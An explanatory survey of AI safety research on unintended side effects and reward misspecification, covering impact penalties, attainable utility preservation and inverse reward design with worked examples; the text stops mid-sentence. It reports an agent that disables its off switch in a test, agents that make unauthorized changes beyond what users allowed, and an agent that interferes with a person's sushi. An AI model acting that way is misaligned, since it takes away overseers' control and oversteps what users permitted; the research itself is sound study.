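# Risk aversion toward features the designer never considered, when the true objective is uncertain

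## What a stated objective leaves out

An AI agent that plans ahead needs an objective, a rule for scoring outcomes so that it can choose between plans. People write these rules by hand or fit them to human judgements, and either way they leave things out. Risk aversion toward unmodeled features is a way to build agents that allow for these omissions. The agent treats its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, stays uncertain about anything the designer didn't consider, and favours plans that would turn out tolerably even if those things matter a great deal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed uncertainty about the objective among several possible remedies for unwanted disruption. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turned the idea into an algorithm that infers the designer's true objective from the written one.

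### The parts of a decision problem

Nearly all of this work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent has a set of actions, such as moving one square north. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step.

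The agent's task is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that brings in the most reward over time. The standard way to keep account of "over time" is a value function. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right],$$

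the total reward to expect from $s$ onward, where the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A value function always belongs to some objective. The same room, with the same vase lying in pieces, has one value for a person who loved the vase and another for a person who never noticed it.

Many reward functions in this literature have a simple form. The designer picks some features, which are measurable properties of a state or a course of action, and gives each a weight. The reward for a whole course of action $\xi$ is then the weighted sum of its feature counts:

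$$r(\xi; w) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(\xi).$$

In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score a robot's route across a grid at +1 for reaching the target, +0.1 for each dirt cell and −0.2 for each grass cell. A route that crosses four dirt cells and two grass cells before reaching the target earns 0.4 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.0. If the grass cells were dirt, it would earn 1.6. The weights set the trade-off between terrains, so crossing one grass cell cancels the reward from two dirt cells.

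The stated objective, or proxy reward, is the function the designer gives the agent. The true objective, or true reward, is the function that would express what the designer wants, and the agent cannot observe it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the same distinction when the stated objective is a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes instead of hand-written code. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback this way.

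A side effect is a change to the world that the stated objective neither requires nor forbids. Even a good goal can lead to side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians, obeys every traffic rule, and drives through puddles at full speed because nobody thought about splashing.

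### Why an omitted feature is not a neutral one

Leaving a feature out of the objective gives it a weight of exactly zero. This is a definite judgment that the feature doesn't matter, even though the designer may have had no opinion about it.

In the standard example, which Amodei and colleagues use, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose the objective deducts one point per step, the direct route takes ten steps and the detour takes twelve. The direct route scores −10 and the detour −12, so the robot walks through the vase. If the owner would deduct 50 points for the loss of the vase, the true scores are −60 and −12. Because the stated objective gives the vase zero weight, the robot would make the same choice if a hundred vases stood in the way, or if the detour were only a hundredth of a step longer. No amount of an omitted feature can offset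 even the smallest gain on the features the objective includes.

A penalty for breaking vases protects the vases but not the electrical socket or the wallpaper. Marklund and colleagues argue that this problem is general, because a designer can patch any one failure after spotting it but cannot list all of them beforehand. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes must contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true objective to stay safe when a very capable agent pursues it. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome and then a long list of fallbacks, because any particular outcome may prove unattainable. This result depends heavily on the assumption that learning the worth of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are more orderly than that, and someone who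 minds broken vases probably minds broken plates. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that the list is long than that writing it is hopeless.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world already reflects what people like. This is partly because people arranged it that way, as when somebody put the vase where it is. It is also partly because humans evolved on Earth, which is why they need the oxygen that the air contains. In both cases, an arbitrary change can spoil more than it can improve. Occasionally an unrequested change is an improvement, and then nobody needs to prevent it.

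In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an agent must sacrifice an omitted feature and when the result is ruinous. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the stated objective mentions fewer than $L$ of them. All $L$ attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. If optimization settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is then at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower one a little, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and score better. That may still be harmless if the lowest level is mild. For ruin, the model needs two more conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold where attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs,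 and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually takes true utility below any given level, regardless of the optimization method.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and users' limited attention caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, the system maximizes its reward at about 7.07 on each, with nothing left for the other two, and true utility drops to about 14.1. If the system started with too little revenue, it may well have raised true utility before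 reaching that point. In the simulated run, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls while the stated score keeps climbing, so early success is poor evidence that the objective is sound.

In the same model, this problem would disappear if the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. A suitably chosen objective over the mentioned attributes would then track true utility exactly. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot would have to avoid changing a large set of attributes that nobody has identified.

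Listing every attribute people value is not enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include all these attributes but give them the wrong relative weights. In their example, a restaurant agent correctly values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objective that increases in both is still maximized by giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. More generally, call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If people rate even one efficient state as terrible, then some objective that includes every attribute leads to it. The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but not how often a designer would choose one. It does mean that carelessly weighted features should be grouped with omitted ones.

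People instruct agents built on language models in ordinary words, and these requests also leave most of the world unmentioned. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change the models made with a list of those the user had authorized. In a typical violation, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of those that met the goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because on those tasks the benchmark counts any change made before asking a question as a violation and automatically treats the goal as met. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs still included unauthorized changes. The benchmark measures permission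 rather than harm, so these figures do not show how much damage such agents do, and the models tested (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among them) have since had successors. Still, completing a task is weak evidence that an agent left everything else alone, since models with nearly equal success rates differed severalfold in how often they made unauthorized changes.

### Not knowing the world and not knowing what people want

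A robot near a vase may not know whether a bump would knock it over, or may know that the vase would fall and break but not whether anybody would mind. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call the first kind empirical uncertainty and the second, where it concerns the reward, specification uncertainty. They treat both as the designer's uncertainty. The designer could in principle write out their own preferences given enough time, but never has enough. Most research on cautious agents instead gives the agent the uncertainty about the reward, as probabilities over possible true objectives.

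The difference matters because each kind of uncertainty calls for different evidence. Better sensors and more practice reduce uncertainty about the world. A robot that breaks ten vases can learn how vases break, but it can't learn from the breakage alone whether the owner cared. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that may observe a scratch on a wall in full detail without knowing that the scratch is unwelcome. Evidence about whether an effect is unwelcome has to come from people, through what they say, what they choose, or how they have arranged their rooms.

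While that evidence is missing, some mistakes are worse than others. If the robot moves a chair and the owner objects, the robot can move it back, but if it breaks a vase, the vase stays broken. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) expresses this difference using reachability. In its simplest version, reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from one state to another. A change is irreversible when no policy has any chance of returning to the earlier state.

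The definition is exact but fits everyday judgement only loosely. Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on whose actions are considered, since a robot that marks a wall may be unable to repaint it, while a decorator can. It also depends on how finely one describes a state. In one of the test environments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent can push a box aside and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot strictly return to the original state. Some irreversible changes are wanted, as when someone asks for an omelette and the eggs have to be broken. Others are bad but minor. Marklund and colleagues class a knocked-over vase as detrimental, because the owner would have been better off without the robot, yet hardly catastrophic. A test for irreversibility therefore identifies changes where a wrong guess about people's wishes will have lasting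 effects, but how much harm it does depends on the true objective.

### Three ways for a feature to go unmodeled

"The designer never considered it" describes situations that put the agent in very different positions. The differences are clear in the grid world of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where a designer, Alice, develops her robot on maps of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot then encounters lava, which she would certainly have penalized had she thought of it.

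In the mildest case, the robot can detect lava and the objective includes a weight for it, but no training map contained any lava. The lava count was zero on every route the robot could have taken, so the weight had no effect on its behaviour. Alice would have seen the same behaviour whether she set the weight to −100 or +100, which means its value was never tested. An agent that knows which maps it was developed on can work this out.

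Avoiding lava is harder when the robot has no lava detector. It receives only raw observations, in the experiment a list of 50 numbers per cell, and Alice fits her reward to samples of the three terrains she knows. Lava produces different numbers, and the fitted formula still gives them a score, perhaps a high one. The data contain evidence that this terrain is new, but nobody has labelled it. To be cautious, the robot has to detect that many formulas agree about dirt, grass and target but disagree about the unfamiliar cell.

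The worst case is a feature that the agent cannot represent at all, either because no sensor responds to it or because no reward function the agent can consider expresses what matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility in a remark about encoding terrain by colour. To illustrate, suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colour values, the target's reward must equal the reward of lava plus the reward of grass. With the target at +1 and grass at −0.2, lava gets +1.2, the highest reward on the map. Every weighted sum that rewards the target and penalizes grass also rewards lava. An agent that examined all of them and prepared for the least favourable would therefore still enter the lava, because caution across a set of possible objectives protects only against the possibilities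 in that set.

In all of these cases, the stated objective leaves out which of the options the agent is about to destroy are worth keeping. The agent could take the same penalty for every option it destroys. This requires no knowledge of people, but it penalizes the loss of a useless option as much as the loss of a valuable one. The agent could instead learn what people value and weight the losses accordingly, but that requires much of the knowledge whose absence caused the problem. Or it could consider many candidate value functions at once, as the agents of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do, and guard against outcomes that are bad under some of them. Can such an agent protect what matters without knowing in advance what that is, and without refusing to change anything?

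## Counting lost options with and without human values

Most irreversibility penalties share one form. At every step, the agents of Krakovna and colleagues receive the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the stated objective and $s'$ is the baseline, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for that distance. The penalty doesn't forbid side effects, so the agent will still cause them if doing so advances the stated objective enough.

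An obvious choice for $d$ is one minus the reachability of the baseline. The penalty for a change is then close to 0 if the agent can quickly undo it and 1, the maximum, if the agent can never undo it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a test of this kind gives the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. An agent that has to make an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, so it has no further reason to be careful.

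### Relative reachability

Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the agent could get to, and not only at the baseline. It uses a graded version of reachability,

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, it reduces to the chance of ever arriving. The penalty is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

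$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;y) - R(s_t;y)\big).$$

For each state $y$, the formula compares how reachable $y$ would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. The maximum with zero discards any gains, and $M$ is the number of states.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten squares in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, giving 20 states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking the vase makes the ten states with a whole vase unreachable, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both. The penalty rises with the damage, but each further vase adds less than the one before.

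Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in the grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. No push there is strictly reversible, but one that leaves the box in a corner also rules out every state where the box is somewhere else. Agents with the cruder penalty took the shortest route and left the box in the corner, while agents with relative reachability took a longer route and left it movable. For each environment, the experimenters tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on a hidden performance score, which stood for the designer's true preferences. This weakens the result as a success for value-neutral penalties, because the choice of $\beta$ relied on human values even though the formula for $d$ contained none.

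The factor $1/M$ gives every state the same weight, so the penalty depends on what someone decides to count as a separate state. Suppose the robot's description of the room also records which of ten flower arrangements stands in the vase. The vase now has eleven possible conditions, ten whole and one broken, and the penalty for breaking it rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, even though people value the vase no more than before. In the cruder description, an irreversible scratch on the skirting board, recorded as present or absent, gets the same penalty as the broken vase.

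### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, put reward functions where relative reachability has states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, none of which has to resemble the true objective. For each of them the agent learns a Q-function: $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward it could collect under $R_i$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. The penalty for an action is the summed change in these values compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

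$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue them if it does nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$, and they suggest interpreting it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated objective $R$ might be. The division also makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then pursue nothing further, so every auxiliary value falls to zero, the penalty before division equals the divisor, and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes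 the task.

The absolute value bars penalize the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The penalty on gains matters when an agent expects its operators to switch it off. Disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost any objective, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues built a small test in which their planning agent left the switch alone and a relative reachability agent disabled it. The planning agent also passed four other tests, including one with a box and one with a person in the way. However, it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, and a version without the model failed the switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same baseline and absolute value. The comparison is therefore evidence about those two choices, but not much evidence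 about whether reward functions are better than states.

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, five were enough to protect the box. If the ability to pursue one objective were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, the designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the box. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a single random reward was enough in later work with larger environments. The intuition is that these abilities rise and fall together, since an agent that has died can pursue neither of two goals and one that moves faster can usually pursue both better. Turner added that in 2019 there was no formal account of why this works.

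A simplified case, in which a patient agent can settle in any state it can reach, shows part of the reason. Under a random reward, the best the agent can do per step is the highest of $n$ random numbers, where $n$ is the number of reachable states. The average of this maximum is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.952 for 20 reachable states and 0.909 for 10. In this case, random rewards count states indirectly, so the results also depend on how finely someone described the room.

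The auxiliary rewards are also weighted by their relative scales. Multiplying all of them by ten changes nothing, because the divisor grows by the same factor, but multiplying only one by ten makes it count ten times as much as each of the others. A designer can also choose the set deliberately. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned about those three jobs as its auxiliary rewards. The robot would then be penalized for disturbing vases, making messes or damaging the equipment. Such a set is no longer value-neutral, since a person picked jobs that matter.

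### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The future-task paper starts from the question of why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If nobody will ever use the room again, a broken vase is no loss. The agent therefore receives, on top of its task reward, a bonus for being able to complete a possible next task:

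$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim F}\big[V^*_i(s)\big], \qquad V^*_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

Task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps an optimal agent takes to get there from $s$. $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. $D$ equals 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because in the model each step has a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the last.

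On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi ends every future task that involves it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To remove the incentive, they imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and give the bonus only once both agents could have completed the task. In a world without chance events, the value of task $i$ becomes $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the real agent needs and $n'$ is the number for the imagined one. If a task would take three steps by default and the agent's behaviour has increased that to five, the agent gets $\gamma^5$ instead of $\gamma^3$. Shortening the task to two steps still earns only $\gamma^3$.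 The sushi tasks no longer earn a bonus, because the imagined agent has let the person eat the sushi.

In such worlds, the bonus produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when the agent has no task, no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy. The proof doesn't cover worlds with random events. If a person comes in for the sushi only one time in ten, the agent should leave the dish alone when the person is coming and should not destroy it when nobody is. An average over both cases captures neither requirement.

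In the tests, the exact version of the method avoided all side effects in the vase and box worlds and in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. An agent rewarded only for reversibility did no better on the puzzle than one with no safeguard, because collecting a coin is irreversible. In a larger puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without any bonus. For this puzzle, the experimenters set $\beta$ to the highest value at which the agent still does its task, which they could find without using the hidden score.

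The baseline policy can run from the start of the episode or restart at every step, but neither option works in every case. If an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and is then penalized for every difference from a world in which it did nothing, it has an incentive to put the vase back and let it break. Restarting the baseline at every step removes that incentive, but it can also remove the incentive to prevent damage. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over. If the baseline restarts once the door is open, the open door becomes the default and the agent gains nothing by closing it. Whether the agent should undo a consequence depends on whether people wanted that consequence. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that an agent should clean up the pollution from a power plant it built but shouldn't cancel out the longer lives that follow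 from a cancer cure, and that telling these cases apart might require some information about human preferences.

### The weights that are already there

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of a single formula:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

The sum is over a set of options $x$, where $V_x$ measures how well the agent can realize each option, $w_x$ is the option's weight, and $f$ determines which changes count. The future-task bonus fits the same pattern, except that it rewards the agent for options that remain, while the other two penalize it for options that are lost.

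| | Options compared | Usual weight on each | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | reaching each state | one over the number of states | losses |
| Attainable utility preservation | doing well under each auxiliary reward | equal, with random rewards | losses and gains |
| Future-task reward | completing each possible next task | one over the number of states | losses |

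There is no way to leave the column of weights blank. Equal weights are a particular answer to the question of what matters, and under a different description of the same room they would be a different answer. This is easiest to see in the future-task version, where $F$ is openly a set of probabilities about what people will ask for next. A uniform $F$ makes a request for flowers in the vase exactly as likely as a request to stand on the third square from the left. (Penalties of this kind can also be derived from uncertainty about the objective, which gives the weights a similar meaning.)

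### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes*, a 2019 AI Alignment Forum post by Stuart Armstrong, gives an example in which equal weights can't come close enough to what people care about for a value-neutral penalty to work. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water standing in front of it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The fastest route takes the robot straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

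Whether the robot can undo kicking over the bucket depends on what people want from the water. If they only need roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water is difficult. If it comes from the last bath that a woman's husband took before he died, the robot cannot replace it. In Armstrong's view, always walking round the bucket is no solution, because nearly every action does irreparable harm according to some conceivable set of preferences. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket over, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

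Alex Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) replied that this misunderstands the purpose of attainable utility preservation. A reasonably far-sighted agent would walk round the bucket anyway, since kicking it disturbs most attainable values. More importantly, the method is meant to keep the agent from taking away people's power, so that they can still get it to do what they want. It doesn't try to work out what it would mean for people to be minimally affected. On this view, losing the bath water may be sad, but the penalty isn't meant to prevent that kind of loss.

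Victoria Krakovna, who comments as Vika, thought the discussion of reversibility and molecules distracted from Armstrong's main objection. She described the objection as being that a penalty that uses no information about preferences can't distinguish a bucket somebody treasures from one nobody wants, so it may penalize both cases equally. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner called it cogent but maintained that there was a deeper disagreement about what the penalty has to achieve.

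In a separate comment, Krakovna proposed two ways for the agent to distinguish the cases. The first is to adjust the strength of the penalty. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can set the strength low, and the robot will kick the bucket. The second is to put weights on the reachable states or on the auxiliary rewards, so that kicking a treasured bucket incurs a larger penalty. People might not have to supply these weights directly, since the agent could infer some of them from how people have arranged their surroundings. She thought a penalty need not be value-neutral, as long as it takes less human input than learning people's values in general. Armstrong agreed completely. He claimed that such methods need some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a small impact.

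Of these two proposals, the weights matter more. If a bucket of tap water is on one path and the bath water is on another of equal length, no setting of the penalty's strength will make the agent favour the right path. The strength is also hard to set. The usual method, which Krakovna described to AXRP, is to start high and reduce it until the agent begins to do something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

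Two other commenters tried to distinguish the buckets without using preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that attainable utility preservation should penalize the loss of a salt mixture more if it is expensive to replace, because the loss sets back every objective that needs the mixture by roughly the cost of remaking it. Donald Hobson pointed to consequences, since a small change in salt content matters a great deal if the water is going into a nuclear reactor. Both suggestions help with the industrial bucket but not with the widow's, because her water has no use, can't be replaced at any price, and wouldn't cause an accident if it were lost.

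Turner's position still holds after this example, but only as a way to prevent outcomes that Marklund and colleagues would call catastrophic rather than detrimental. An agent can ruin the bath water and still leave people able to switch it off or give it a better objective, and a value-neutral penalty may be enough to guarantee that much. However, the formula measures what the agent could achieve, while the loss that matters is in what people can achieve. Turner said on AXRP that a big part of the reason for measuring the agent's abilities is convenience, because nobody knows how to write down the actions open to a human being. If people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, their losses are limited, provided that the robot's abilities are a fair guide to theirs. Turner had also become less hopeful about using such penalties to restrain very powerful systems.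 Even with a correct measure of impact, competing developers would each be tempted to allow their own systems a little more of it.

### Effects that are harmless or welcome

In the bucket example, the penalty is too small for the loss of something precious. Lindner and colleagues are equally concerned about penalties for harmless changes. They consider an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production but penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same product equally fast, but one releases a tonne of something toxic and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. The system will choose the toxic reaction however strong the penalty is, until the penalty is so strong that it prefers to shut the plant down. Adjusting $\lambda$ can't fix this, because the penalty ranks the two reactions in the wrong order.

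A penalty on change also discourages good side effects. For example, it would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if the system found a way to do so without causing harm or interfering with its job. Good surprises are probably much rarer than bad ones. The plant example is more worrying because the problem there arises from a choice between harmless and harmful waste, without any surprise.

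Highly sensitive environments make the problem worse. A robot that walks across a field alters next month's weather, and so does one that deliberately sets off a hurricane. An agent that predicts well enough to trace both effects will incur a penalty for every step it takes. The designer must then choose between a penalty so strong that the agent stands still and one so weak that it permits the hurricane. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, though a coarse description still has to include the weather. The difference between the two cases is how much people mind the effects.

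Attainable utility preservation can make such distinctions, since a designer can choose auxiliary value functions that fall when the waste is toxic and stay level when it is oxygen. But these functions would then have to be roughly right about every state the plant could end up in, and Lindner and colleagues observe that designers can misspecify them like any other reward. They call how to specify value here an open problem.

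### Taking the weights from people

The change to the formula is small. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state in relative reachability its own weight $w_s$, learned from human feedback. The future-task paper suggests learning the task probabilities $F$ in the same way. With good weights, an agent would receive a larger penalty for the bath water than for tap water, and a larger one for toxic waste than for oxygen.

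Weights on single states are a clumsy way to express that people don't care about something. The room in the earlier example has ten squares, one vase and a skirting board that may be scratched, which makes 40 states. Suppose the owner cares only about the vase, so the designer spreads the weight evenly over the 20 states in which it is whole. The penalty for breaking the vase is now 1. The penalty for scratching the skirting board is still 0.5, because the robot can no longer reach the half of the weighted states in which the board is unscratched. This penalty disappears only if the designer stops recording scratches, so that the scratched and unscratched versions of the room become one state. Krakovna told AXRP that she expected preferences to enter mainly through the description of the world, and that this description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference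 people care about. With such a description, separate weights might not be necessary.

This brings back much of the original difficulty, because deciding which differences to record means deciding which features matter. The agent receives no penalty for destroying a feature that the designer leaves out of the description, just as it receives none for destroying a feature missing from the stated objective. Weights don't avoid the problem. Thirty yes-or-no features already make over a billion states, too many to rate one at a time, so the agent has to work out the weights from a shorter list of features that people have thought of. If it learns the weights from the same feedback as its main objective, both are likely to be wrong about the same things, and the penalty will be weakest where the agent most needs it.

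Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that building preferences into a penalty may be no easier than learning values in general. She thought a separate part of the reward that specifies what to leave alone would probably be easier for people to inspect. The future-task paper offers another possible advantage, because its value-neutral penalty could be the starting point for a learned reward. Every difference the agent can detect would begin with some weight, and human feedback would reduce the weight of things that don't matter. An overlooked feature would keep its initial weight instead of falling to zero, so an oversight would lead to needless caution about scratches rather than a broken vase. This works only for features the agent's description already includes, and it needs enough feedback to lower the weight of irrelevant ones such as the weather. Neither of Krakovna's papers tests learned weights,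 so the amount of feedback needed is unknown.

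## Inferring the true objective from the stated one

A penalty that protects what people value needs information about their values, and the designer has already supplied some by writing an objective. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extracts that information. The agent treats the stated objective and the environment in which the designer developed it as evidence, and computes a posterior probability for each possible true objective. It becomes fairly sure of a feature's weight if a wrong value would have caused visible trouble during development, and otherwise stays uncertain.

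### A model of the designer

Alice can recognize a good route, but she can't write down numbers that express her wishes exactly. She tries some weights on a training map, watches where the robot goes, and adjusts them until the routes look right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers work this way. The better the behaviour a stated reward produces in the training environment, as judged by the true objective, the more likely the designer is to have written it, but they don't extend this assumption to behaviour in other environments.

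Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the stated ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ will cross, on average, certain numbers of dirt cells, grass cells and so on. Write these feature counts as $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. The true value of the behaviour is then $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$, the weighted sum of the counts, and the model of the designer is

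$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big).$$

$\beta$ measures how good Alice is at choosing weights. At $\beta = 0$ she picks them at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always picks weights that produce the best available behaviour. The stated weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce, so two rewards that send the robot along the same training routes count as the same evidence.

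Bayes' rule turns the model around, from the probability of the stated weights given the true ones to the probability of the true ones given the stated:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the agent's probability for $w$ before it considers the stated reward. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward $v$ that Alice could have written. It is large if other stated rewards would have served her well with $w$ as the true objective.

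### Grass and lava

Suppose the training map offers two routes that differ only in grass. One crosses no grass and the other crosses two cells of it. The robot assigns equal probability to a true grass weight of −1 and of +1, and $\beta$ is 1. Alice could have written a reward that leads to the grassy route or one that leads to the grass-free route, and she wrote the second.

If the true weight is −1, her route is worth 0 and the alternative −2. The probability that she would write what she wrote is $e^0/(e^0+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If the true weight is +1, the alternative is worth +2 and the probability is $e^0/(e^0+e^{2})$, or 0.12. Since the prior was even, the posterior is also 0.88 to 0.12. With $\beta = 2$, it would be 0.98 to 0.02.

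The numerator is $e^0 = 1$ in both cases because the chosen route has no grass on it, so all the evidence comes from the normalizing constant. If Alice liked grass, she could have done better by writing a different reward, but she didn't. The result therefore depends on which rewards the robot thinks she could have written. If her software accepted only rewards that lead round the grass, her choice would not be evidence either way, and the posterior would stay at one half. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that an agent usually can't observe the options a person was choosing from, and that a wrong guess about them can spoil the inference.

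Suppose the true lava weight is −10, 0 or +10, each with a prior probability of one third. The training map has no lava, so this weight affects neither the numerator nor any term of the normalizing constant, and the posterior probability of each value is still one third.

| True weight on grass | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| +1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

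This robot treats the value of lava as uncertain. A robot that took the stated reward literally would assign lava a single value, probably zero because Alice never considered it.

### Approximating the normalizing constant

The normalizing constant has two terms in the example, but in general it has one for every reward that Alice could have written. To compute each term, the agent must solve a planning problem to find out how a robot with that reward would behave. Three weights with 20 possible settings each would require 8,000 planning problems, and 50 weights would give too many combinations to list.

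The first approximation is to sample. The agent draws some rewards $w_1, w_2, \dots$ at random, plans with each, records the feature counts $\phi_i$, and uses

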